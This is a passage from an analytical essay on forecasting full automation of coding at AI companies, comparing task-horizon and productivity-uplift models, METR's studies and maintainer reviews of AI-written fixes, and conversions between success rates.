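| Human labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |

Software and computing power together increase effective compute about 13-fold a year. On Kwa's curve, each doubling of effective compute adds the same amount to the log-odds of automation, ln(f / (1 − f)). In a rough hand calculation with 1/v set to 3, near the middle of his range, the log-odds rise by 0.86 a year. Going from 37.5% automation (log-odds of −0.51) to 99% (4.60) then takes six years, until the start of 2032. Kwa's simulations, which also include the feedback from automation and the later slowdown in compute, have a median in 2032 too.

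Reaching 99% in this model isn't the same as having an automated coder. Kwa doesn't separate coding from choosing experiments, so his 99% covers more than coding. But his curve never reaches 100%, so the staff is always needed for some of the work. In the AI Futures Project's model, the curve for coding automation levels off above 100%, by default at 105%, so AI can eventually do all the coding. Kwa calls the 105% "somewhat arbitrary". The AI Futures Project argues that with a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always do some important coding tasks better than AI, which it considers unrealistic.

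That is a good reason to expect a crossing, but it doesn't establish where the ceiling is. With a ceiling of 105%, AI does all the coding when the underlying S-curve reaches 95%, whereas a ceiling of 101% requires the S-curve to reach 99%. At a logistic growth rate of 0.86 a year, the lower ceiling delays the crossing by nearly two years.

### From rising uplift to a horizon of 14 years

Kwa's figure for the required horizon comes from an exchange with Lifland about the note, not from the model itself. He started from an estimate on the AI Futures Project's website that having AI at the start of 2026 was like having 1.6 times as many software engineers. By his formula, this meant AI had automated 1 − 1/1.6, or 37.5%, of the work. He assumed that the share a year earlier was at most 20%. The log-odds of the automated share therefore rose by at least 0.88, from −1.39 or lower to −0.51, in a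 year when the best task horizon grew about eightfold.

Kwa extended this line to 95% automation, which roughly corresponds to full coding automation in the AI Futures Project's model. The log-odds at 95% are 2.94, so they still had to rise by 3.46, which is 3.95 times their rise during 2025. If each further rise of that size comes with another eightfold increase in horizon, the horizon must become 8^3.95, or about 3,700, times as long. Kwa put the required horizon at 14 years and contrasted it with Lifland's 125 years.

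Kwa didn't say which starting horizon or success rate he used. Dividing 14 work years by 3,700 gives a starting horizon of 7.6 hours. That is fairly close to the best 50% horizons of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes, while the best 80% horizons were probably around an hour. The 14 years is therefore probably a horizon at 50% success, whereas Lifland's 125 years is at 80%. With the usual fivefold gap between 50% and 80% horizons, Kwa's figure becomes about three years at 80%, which matches Kokotajlo's original requirement and is about 1/45 of Lifland's.

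The argument is a serious challenge to very long horizon requirements. If AI went from automating less than a fifth of the work to more than a third while horizons grew eightfold, it is hard to see why automating the rest should require horizons to grow 250,000-fold, roughly from one hour to 125 work years. Anyone who believes in the longer requirement has to explain why automation would slow down so much. One possible reason is that AI took over the easy tasks first. Kwa thought the main remaining uncertainty was whether later automation would be as easy as what he had already observed.

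However, the answer depends heavily on the starting numbers. During the exchange, Lifland noticed that the website was out of date and that the group's uplift estimate should have been 1.8. Using that figure in the same calculation cuts the required horizon to about one year. Other small changes to the starting numbers have equally large effects.

| Uplift at the start of 2026 | Automation a year earlier | Horizon at 95% automation |
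|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 20% | About 100,000 work years |
| 1.6 | 20% | 14 work years |
| 1.8 | 20% | 1.1 work years |
| 1.6 | 10% | About three work months |

Kwa treated 20% as a maximum, so his figure of 14 years is also a maximum if uplift was 1.6. But nobody at the time could reliably tell an uplift of 1.4 from one of 1.8.

Lifland replied that he doubted uplift gave much tighter estimates than horizons, because there was so little evidence about its size, its trend or whether an S-curve described it properly. He objected less to the idea that it might do as well as horizons or slightly better. He also thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model's forecast. After discussing it, they agreed that by the end of 2026 uplift could plausibly be the better basis for forecasts. Kwa hoped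 to have convincing data by the middle of the year.

### The August 2026 update

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project still called METR's horizon trend "the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation", but by August it preferred measured speed-up, or uplift. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, and that people disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow superexponentially. They think the uplift an automated coder would bring is much less uncertain, and that the shape of the growth matters less.

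Their simplest version has three inputs. Without AI, uplift is 1, so the part due to AI is uplift minus 1. They assume that this part doubles at regular intervals:

months left = D × log2((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were 5 months for the doubling time (D), 2 for present uplift (U_now) and 20 for uplift when the automated coder arrives (U_AC). The part of uplift due to AI, which is uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

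The definition of an automated coder doesn't require an uplift of 20, and the second laboratory in the earlier example met it with an uplift of 2.1. The higher number reflects a guess that by the time AI can do the last and hardest coding task at all, it will probably do everything else very quickly, and engineers working with it will get a great deal done. The group's full model gives an uplift of 32 in the median case. Lifland and his co-authors think the true number is somewhat lower because the model doesn't account for AI doing some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

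Requiring an uplift of 32 instead of 20 delays Kokotajlo's date by only three and a half months, whereas raising his required horizon from one year to Lifland's 125 years adds seven doublings, or 28 months at four months each. Uplift is clearly the better mark in this respect. But uncertainty about the present uplift offsets this advantage, as the same formula shows when only the starting uplift changes.

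| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the number comes from | Months until uplift reaches 20 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's follow-up trial | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's follow-up trial | 33 | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 13 | Autumn 2027 |

The doubling time is no more certain. It comes mainly from two surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift. The first gave a median of 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second a geometric mean of 4 for Claude Mythos Preview. Subtracting 1 from each leaves 0.25 and 3, a twelvefold increase in seven months, or a doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the general trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five months,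 partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

Kokotajlo accepts that the employees probably overestimate their uplift but argues that this wouldn't affect the doubling time unless the bias was growing. He is right if people exaggerate their gain by a constant factor. If they reported twice their real gain both times, their true uplift went from 1.125 to 2.5, and the gain still increased twelvefold. A larger worry is that the surveys covered different groups and used different averages, so part of the increase might have nothing to do with AI.

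The full model uses uplift less directly. It depends on how much uplift AI provides now, whether coding tasks have a long tail of difficulty that AI will take a long time to master, and what level of ability AI needs to do them all. When the group uses horizons, it sets that level by choosing a required horizon. When it uses uplift, it uses the doubling time to calculate the level at which an automated coder arrives, so it doesn't have to choose a required horizon or even a required uplift. This method assumes that the current growth of uplift is evidence about the tail of hard tasks that AI can't yet do.

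Brendan Halstead, the third author, thinks the last obstacle to AI working alone could be what he calls "epistemics and alignment", meaning roughly whether AI judges its own work well and does what its users want. If these improve more slowly than narrow technical skill, the uplift trend could slow just before AI is ready to work alone. Redwood Research similarly found that poor judgement was the biggest obstacle in its own projects.

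The AI Futures Project introduced a third method, which relates the leading AI developer's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, and a rise of that size recently took about a year. The forecasters extend this relation and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first had an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, and customers pay for work they find useful. But revenue depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. Like Claude Code's sales, it may also reflect uplift more than an ability to replace programmers.

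All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weak evidence, because all three methods feed into the same model of effective compute and the same people chose the inputs. The group says it tried to choose them without looking at the results first, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters. The three authors' final medians for an automated coder still ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland.

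### What trials and counts have found

METR ran the best-known controlled trial of uplift in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in codebases they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models are long out of date, so we can infer little from the trial about present systems, but it is still the best reason to distrust self-reported uplift.

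METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models did speed developers up, with a measured uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part, or kept tasks out of the study, when they expected AI to help a lot. This left the trial with too many tasks on which AI was of little use.

Trials that compare time per task can also miss the speed-up when developers run several agents at once, as people now do. Suppose a developer runs three agents in parallel and each task takes an hour, the same as without AI. The trial would show no uplift, even though the developer finishes three times as much work. METR concluded that this design was no longer reliable and began to look at alternatives, including automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave behind. Kwa suggests estimating f in a similar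 way, by taking records of realistic work, judging which attempts succeeded and comparing their difficulty with tasks of known length. This would help with the measurement but bring task length back into a method meant to avoid it.

Studies that count output instead of time avoid the problem of parallel agents and tend to find larger effects. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) by 2.09. Pull requests are an unreliable measure, because AI makes it easy to produce many small ones. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The same tools therefore multiply output by up to 2.8 if output means coding activity, or by 1.3 if it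 means releases.

Part of this difference may disappear as companies learn to review and ship more code. It may also mean that much of the extra code wasn't worth writing. In either case, a forecaster who puts 2.8 into the August formula is using the wrong measure, because an automated coder has to keep the whole project progressing.

Even past uplift is still uncertain. When the AI Futures Project checked its 2025 scenario against events, uplift was further behind the scenario than other measures were, partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of uplift at the scenario's start.

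### Code written, uplift and staff replaced

Anthropic reported in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. Putting 80% into Kwa's formula would give an uplift of 5, but this figure can't be used as f because f is the share of all the work, weighted by the human time it would take, and writing code is only part of an engineer's work.

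Suppose a project takes 100 hours without AI, with 30 spent writing code and 70 spent planning, reviewing and finding bugs. AI now writes 80% of the code, which saves 24 hours, but engineers spend an extra ten hours checking it. The project takes 86 hours, so the uplift is about 1.16. AI hasn't replaced the engineers, since every project still needs them. The company could employ fewer engineers or start more projects, and its choice would depend on demand for software as much as on AI.

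The three quantities can also move in the opposite order. An AI that wrote only a tenth of the code but found faults that used to take engineers weeks to find could bring a large uplift. An AI that completed a small share of projects from start to finish would bring little uplift, but it would be better evidence that the company could one day do without its engineers.

Anthropic's other figure comes closer to this last quantity. In September the company said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led what, so the level is uncertain. The increase is more impressive than the level. The figure can't be converted into uplift. It would mean an uplift of 1.35 only if people had spent no time on that 26% and AI had not helped with the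 rest, and neither is true.

OpenAI announced in the same month that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration*, it defines this as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The name is fair, because interns increase what a team gets done but even excellent ones need people to direct them, and OpenAI's staff had to intervene in more than half of the longer tasks that its agents completed.

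### METR's assessment of Anthropic and the November update

Kwa and Lifland had both asked for better data, and in November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study so far. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and examined internal results, including those of unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they also interviewed about 15 employees.

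METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty.

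The estimate depends heavily on the method. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a speed-up of 1.9. Lorica notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the 1.9 to 1.4. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

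The 1.7-times speed-up is in research progress, not in labour. In Kwa's model, it takes a labour uplift of about 6 if α is 0.3, or 14 if α is 0.2. METR's result therefore suggests that uplift at Anthropic is much higher than the 2 that Kokotajlo assumed in August, unless labour matters more to research than Kwa thinks.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and a gain for individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

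If one took the figure of 12 literally anyway, Kwa's formula would put automation at 92%. The August formula would put Anthropic four months from an automated coder, because the gain would only have to grow from 11 to 19. Yet METR found that people still controlled the research and used AI mostly as an assistant, with only some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Perhaps the employees exaggerated. But Anthropic may also resemble the first laboratory in the earlier example, which had a very high uplift and no automated coder. In that case, extrapolating uplift would not show when Anthropic will have one.

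Within a week of METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project responded. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI adds about 0.7 to the original speed of 1. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the boldest of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

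The update focuses on the group's next milestone after the automated coder, the superhuman AI researcher. This milestone is now also defined in terms of layoffs, as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The update forecasts it for 2027, earlier than Lifland's August median for the automated coder, the easier milestone.

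None of the five simple models in the update uses a required horizon. One extends employees' reports of their uplift and gives mid-2028. Another extends Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does at each level of autonomy and gives late 2027. The update also includes a rerun of the existing model, keeping only the simulations that agreed with METR's estimate of the present speed-up. This uses a measurement of what AI is already doing to select among the model's assumptions, including those about horizons. It is close to what Kwa had recommended in February, although the measurement is of overall progress, not coding.

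The new forecast is only as reliable as METR's estimate, which outsiders can't properly check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals, saying that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

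Anthropic already uses a measured speed-up as an official threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company's policy for managing risks from its models defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the reason. She reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already met this threshold, while the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is consistent with both. If researchers with 11 weeks of access can't settle whether a speed-up has reached 2, companies will need much better measurements to tell when coding uplift has reached 20.

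## How test tasks differ from a laboratory's coding

Jurkovic's median estimate of the required horizon was 1.5 work months, while Lifland's eventually reached about 125 work years, roughly 1,000 times as long. The table breaks that difference into steps.

| Estimate of the required horizon | Median | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, April 2025 | 1.5 months | |
| Lifland, April 2025, real laboratory tasks | 6 months | 4-fold (2 doublings) |
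| Lifland, April 2025, METR's scale | 10 years | 20-fold (4.3 doublings) |
| Lifland, December 2025, METR's scale | 125 years | 12.5-fold (3.6 doublings) |

Disagreement about how long a laboratory's projects are accounts for only the first two doublings. Converting real work to METR's scale accounts for four more, or for all eight of the others if the step to 125 years also comes from conversion.

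This split treats Jurkovic's figure as an estimate of real work, although he gave it on METR's scale and did not convert it. If he had applied Lifland's factor of 20 without saying so, he would have been claiming that a system able to do 13-hour laboratory jobs could replace the whole coding staff. Nothing in his reasoning suggests he meant this, and more likely he saw little difference between the two scales. The spread therefore depends mainly on how much harder a laboratory's coding is for AI than METR's tasks of the same length, and there is some evidence on that.

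### Knowing the code

Lifland's evidence that METR's contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as people who know the code comes from a very small experiment. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from one of METR's code repositories. They compared how long outside contractors and the repository's maintainers, who are responsible for the code, took to resolve them. They have both times for only four of the issues. Three took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor between 69 and 93 minutes. The fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's version still needed changes.

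The contractors needed between 64 and 93 extra minutes on every job. That looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the code than a constant multiple of the maintainers' time. If the extra time stayed at 90 minutes, a job that takes a maintainer eight hours would take a contractor only 19% longer. This fits Lifland's view that familiarity matters less on long jobs.

The three AI models that METR tried on these issues did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. The models failed all of about 30 attempts at one five-minute job, which was to write simple comments in ten files. But contractors struggled because they had to look up unfamiliar tools, while the models knew the tools and had trouble with the wider codebase. A contractor's time is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a task will be for an AI.

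A later study suggests that context can matter much less. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken people who knew the code 1.3 hours on average, and the model had a horizon of about an hour on METR's suite. With b = 0.6, METR's formula predicts that such a model would succeed at 44% of 1.3-hour tasks, but only 17% if contractors would have needed five times as long. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time (95% confidence interval 19% to 57%), so the maintainers' times predicted the result fairly well.

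Both projects document their code thoroughly and hold their discussions in public, so a newcomer can read most of what the maintainers know. An agent would find it harder to join an AI company whose engineers make decisions in conversation, though the company can supply context. METR notes on its page of current figures that agents, like contractors, have much less context in its tests than professionals have in their daily work. An agent with good notes from a month of earlier jobs in the same codebase would have an advantage it lacks in METR's tests.

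### Skill, mess and colleagues

A difference in skill persists on long jobs, while the effect of unfamiliarity with the code fades, because a faster engineer is faster every week. The size of the skill difference is unknown, since METR's maintainers may have been more skilled than the contractors as well as more familiar with the code, and four comparisons can't separate the two effects. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners were much more skilled than the average software engineer, though engineers at leading AI companies would be faster still. It's plausible that they would be twice as fast as the baseliners, but hard to believe they would be twenty times as fast.

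The evidence is better on messiness, the ways real work is less tidy than a test. Kwa and colleagues scored their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 such features, including novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But their success rates rose about as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones, with no sign of levelling off.

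Jurkovic used these results to estimate how far performance on messy tasks lagged behind performance on cleaner ones. For tasks of less than an hour, the best success rate on the messier ones was about 60% in February 2025, a level that models had passed on the cleaner ones 15 months earlier, in November 2023. For longer tasks, Lifland and Jurkovic report a lag of seven months. At METR's long-run doubling time of about seven months, lags of this size mean that the task horizon is two to four times shorter on messy tasks.

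A laboratory's work is messier than any of the test tasks. Even the messiest task comes with a scoring program. Very few tasks penalize a single mistake, whereas an engineer who launches a large training run with the wrong setting can waste weeks of computing. The files in a METR task also change only when the agent edits them, but an engineer who spends three days on a change may find that colleagues have rewritten the code it depends on.

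There may also be no single conversion rate. METR's note discusses SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs with real prices. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, yet OpenAI found that price didn't correlate with a model's success rate, a result the note describes as still unexplained. If length poorly predicts difficulty for models in some kinds of paid work, converting that work into METR's hours makes little sense.

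METR's published horizons provide no evidence about collaboration, because each task is done alone. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra points out that one person can write a simple browser game in a day by making a hundred small decisions, and that dividing the work would only cause trouble. A project of several months usually needs to be divided, and she notes that dividing it well is a job in itself. She guesses that it might take two months to split a six-month project so cleanly that people could carry it out with no view of the whole. Agents might manage with less tidy divisions, since they are cheap and patient enough to keep far more thorough records than human teams do.

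Teamwork also makes the length of a project ambiguous. If ten engineers finish a project in five weeks, each has worked 200 hours, for a total of 2,000, or a full work year. Planned Obsolescence reports that one of Cotra's colleagues suggested that the time a large team needs may be a better measure of difficulty than the time one person would need alone. The choice hardly matters for METR's tasks so far, because they are short enough that a team would save little time. For the ten-engineer project, it changes the length by a factor of up to ten, which is more than half of Lifland's original conversion on a logarithmic scale.

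### Passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer

In its August 2025 study, METR also examined whether the open-source projects could have used the agent's code. Its staff reviewed 15 of the submissions and found none ready to merge into a project's main code. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. None of those four included adequate tests of its own, three had missing or substandard documentation, and three broke the project's rules on formatting or types. In one, the agent correctly wrote a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji, but it added unnecessary checks and ignored an existing function that would have done part of the work.

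The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four submissions usable, about a third of the 1.3 hours that maintainers spent on an average issue. By this estimate, the agent could save most of the labour on the issues it solved, but each submission still needed more work from a coder.

Fifteen submissions from one model are little to go on, and the reviewers didn't work on the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study with maintainers. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source projects, in which a program tests each fix. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 fixes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and didn't tell the maintainers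 which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Many of their objections were about code quality, but some fixes broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their fixes than on the automated tests.

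METR also converted the results into task horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when tests graded its code and eight minutes when maintainers did, a difference of about a factor of six. For the other models, the factor ranged from two for the oldest to about 20 for GPT-5, which wrote noticeably worse code than Anthropic's models. These horizons are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

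The factor of six probably exaggerates the problem. METR seems to have calculated the horizons from the maintainers' raw decisions, and the maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written code too. A fairer standard might be half the human acceptance rate, or 34%. If b is again 0.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would meet that standard on tasks of up to about 17 minutes, and the factor would fall to three.

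METR doesn't claim to have found a lasting limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt, without the chance a human contributor would have to respond to comments. Better instructions might have prevented many of the faults. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality. Maintainers' acceptance rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference wasn't statistically significant when METR looked only at the models that had led the benchmark at their release.

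How far these results apply to a laboratory depends on the kind of code it writes. All the projects in both studies are mature and require thorough documentation and tidy style. A script that a researcher runs once and throws away needs neither. The code that trains a frontier model has to stay reliable while hundreds of people change it, so poor structure would do at least as much harm there as in an open-source project. METR thinks it somewhat unlikely that such standards will matter less once AI does most of the work, because they become more useful as projects grow.

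### Where tests are harder than the job

Some differences are reasons to set the required horizon lower. Lifland gave the example of scoring programs that are stricter than any colleague would be. In the SWE-bench study, maintainers reviewed 31 fixes for 27 issues that had failed the tests, and found only one issue where the program had rejected an acceptable fix. Strict scoring therefore seems to have made little difference there. But the sample was small and not random, and people had already screened the benchmark for unfair tests. The result is also weak evidence about how strict the scoring is in METR's own suite.

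Kwa and colleagues also suspect that they have underestimated the length of METR's longest tasks. Fewer than half of the human attempts at many of these tasks succeed, and METR leaves out the failures. Suppose one person finishes a task in ten hours and two others, who would have needed 30, give up. METR records ten hours, so an AI that completes the task gets credit for much less work than most people would have needed to do. Correcting for this would raise AI systems' horizons and bring them closer to any given threshold.

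The RE-Bench tasks may be harsh for a different reason. The people whose average score sets the pass mark were allowed to use AI tools, so the mark may be higher than it would be without them. METR also used fairly basic scaffolds in these studies, and a company trying to replace its engineers would presumably put more effort into getting good work out of its agents.

A more lasting bias works in the opposite direction, because AI companies can train their models on any task that a program can grade, and they do a great deal of such training. METR notes that a gradable test will therefore overestimate real-world ability unless it is more realistic than the companies' training tasks, which is hard to achieve. If training improves performance on METR's kind of task faster than on a laboratory's, each hour of laboratory work will correspond to more and more hours on METR's scale. This is perhaps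 the best reason to raise the conversion rate over time, as Lifland appears to have done.

### How large a conversion the evidence supports

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates a twofold to threefold gap between METR's suite and random tasks inside AI companies, and he says the gap doesn't seem to be growing rapidly. He gives no data for the estimate, but it is the most direct comparison because, unlike the others, it concerns work at these companies.

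OpenAI's figures suggest a larger gap. With b = 0.6, its agents' 35% success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours implies a 50% horizon of just under three hours. On METR's tasks, recent models can reportedly manage a work week, which is 14 times as long. Some of this gap may be unrelated to coding, because research tasks can also require ideas and judgement about results.

The next table applies each of these ratios to Lifland's estimate that a system must handle six-month laboratory projects.

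| Source of the ratio | Hours on METR's scale per hour of laboratory work | Horizon required on METR's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's estimate for random company tasks | 2 to 3 | 1 to 1.5 years |
| Messier tasks in METR's suite | 2 to 4 | 1 to 2 years |
| Maintainers' reviews of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 to 6 | 1.5 to 3 years |
| OpenAI's success rate on half-day research tasks | about 14 | about 7 years |
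| Lifland, April 2025 | 20 | 10 years |
| Lifland, December 2025, if real projects still take six months | 250 | 125 years |

Lifland's original factor of 20 is at the high end of what this evidence supports. Multiplying the effects of messiness and maintainers' standards gives a factor of 6 to 24, although the two overlap because both involve judgements that aren't scored automatically. A factor of 250 is about ten times the top of that range. It would require some difficulty that hardly shows in tasks of a few minutes or hours but becomes severe over months. Early design mistakes that stay hidden for most of a project are a plausible example. The measured ratios all come from short tasks, so they can't rule this out.

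Jurkovic makes no conversion, which also looks wrong. If an hour of laboratory work equals two or three hours on METR's scale, his 1.5 months is only two or three weeks of a laboratory's work, but he and Lifland guessed that even the shorter difficult coding projects take about a month. Kokotajlo's one year fits the lower ratios best, although he didn't derive it from them.

### A month of which tasks?

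Greenblatt's estimates show how much a one-month threshold depends on the kind of task. He estimates a 50% horizon of a month to several years for easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas, assuming publicly available models, well-designed scaffolding and a budget similar to what a human would cost. His evidence included his own experiments and a C compiler that Claude had written almost entirely by itself. Planned Obsolescence gives a similar figure of more than 100 hours for extremely well-specified tasks, and contrasts these with METR's tasks, which leave more for the agent to work out.

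Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on these tasks would be years to decades, while the 90% horizon would still be more like hours or days. An AI might therefore complete a year-long project but fail at a week-long one.

Greenblatt had expected horizons on easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, not 20 times. He now thinks well over 100 times is also plausible. He attributes most of the difference to the tasks themselves, not to better scaffolding.

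Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model on METR's chart at the time, had a 12-hour horizon. Applying Greenblatt's ratios to that horizon gives three very different distances from a one-month threshold.

| Kind of task | Approximate 50% horizon, early 2026 | Doublings needed to reach a work month |
|---|---|---|
| Easily checked, no new ideas | 6 work weeks | None |
| METR's suite | 12 hours | 4 |
| Random tasks inside an AI company | 4 to 6 hours | 5 |

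A one-month horizon at 50% success on easily checked tasks is clearly too short to mark an automated coder. AI had reached that horizon by the spring of 2026, but AI companies still needed their programmers, and OpenAI's agents still needed frequent help from its staff in September. This doesn't refute Jurkovic, whose estimate refers to METR's scale and probably to 80% success. A one-month horizon on a company's own tasks would be a much stronger sign than one on easily checked tasks or on METR's scale, but no published measurement comes close to showing it.

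The significance of an AI finishing a month-long project therefore depends on how much of a laboratory's coding resembles that project. Greenblatt thinks only a small part of current AI research and development does, partly because so much of it involves ideas and judgement about experiments. Coding alone should fit better. His examples of coding that fits include building well-specified internal tools, and writing a faster version of an experiment when the researcher has described it precisely and the AI can check it against a slow version known to be correct. Preparing the environments in which companies train their models is a doubtful case, because a flawed environment is hard to recognise.

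Optimising a full-scale training run is mostly unlike the test tasks. An engineer might rearrange the work so that thousands of chips spend less time waiting for one another but sometimes use slightly outdated results. The program would run faster and pass every small test, but it might take an expensive experiment to find out whether the change made the model worse. An agent can't repeat that experiment hundreds of times while it looks for its mistake.

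## How reliable, how fast and how cheap

A required horizon means little without a success rate, because mistakes matter far more when an engineer is setting up a large training run than when writing a throwaway script. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 80%, and the AI Futures Project kept that rate in its later model.

### Why forecasters chose 80%

Lifland and Jurkovic say that a system with the same mix of strengths as a company's human coders would need a success rate somewhat below 50%, because the humans would score no better. About half of the people who finish one of METR's tasks take longer than its stated length, and others never finish. Lifland and Jurkovic count an AI's success only if it is at least as fast and cheap as a person, so it faces a deadline that most people would miss.

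Today's systems need a higher success rate because extra time helps them less when they fail. A person who misses the deadline can often finish the next day. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that an AI with a 40% success rate at human speed and cost would reach only 45% to 50% if it could take ten times as long. They thought such a system might need a success rate above 90%. But they expected a superhuman coder to be much better at planning and correcting its mistakes, so they lowered the figure to 80%.

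Convenience was another reason to choose 80%, since METR publishes 80% horizons and forecasters can extrapolate them directly. One of the METR paper's main authors later called the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought" in METR's January note. Lifland and Jurkovic described their choice as highly uncertain but left that uncertainty out of their simulation. They reasoned, correctly, that a forecaster could express any change in the success rate as a change in the horizon, but that change can be very large.

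### Converting one success rate into another

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the conversion for the logistic curve:

h_p = h50 × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h_p is the horizon at success rate p, and β sets how steep the curve is. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, β is about 0.86. This is the same steepness as b = 0.6 in METR's earlier formula, which counts task length in doublings. For a 99% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 1/99, so with that β the horizon is about 1/207 of the 50% horizon. A system with a 50% horizon of one work month, or 167 hours, would have a 99% horizon of about 48 minutes.

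A simpler curve comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, supposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counted in minutes of human work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

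h_p = h50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80%, 90% and 99% horizons are then about 3, 7 and 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as the logistic one, with one parameter fewer. We would expect such a curve if a long task were a chain of steps, any of which could ruin the whole task, and agents were bad at repairing earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

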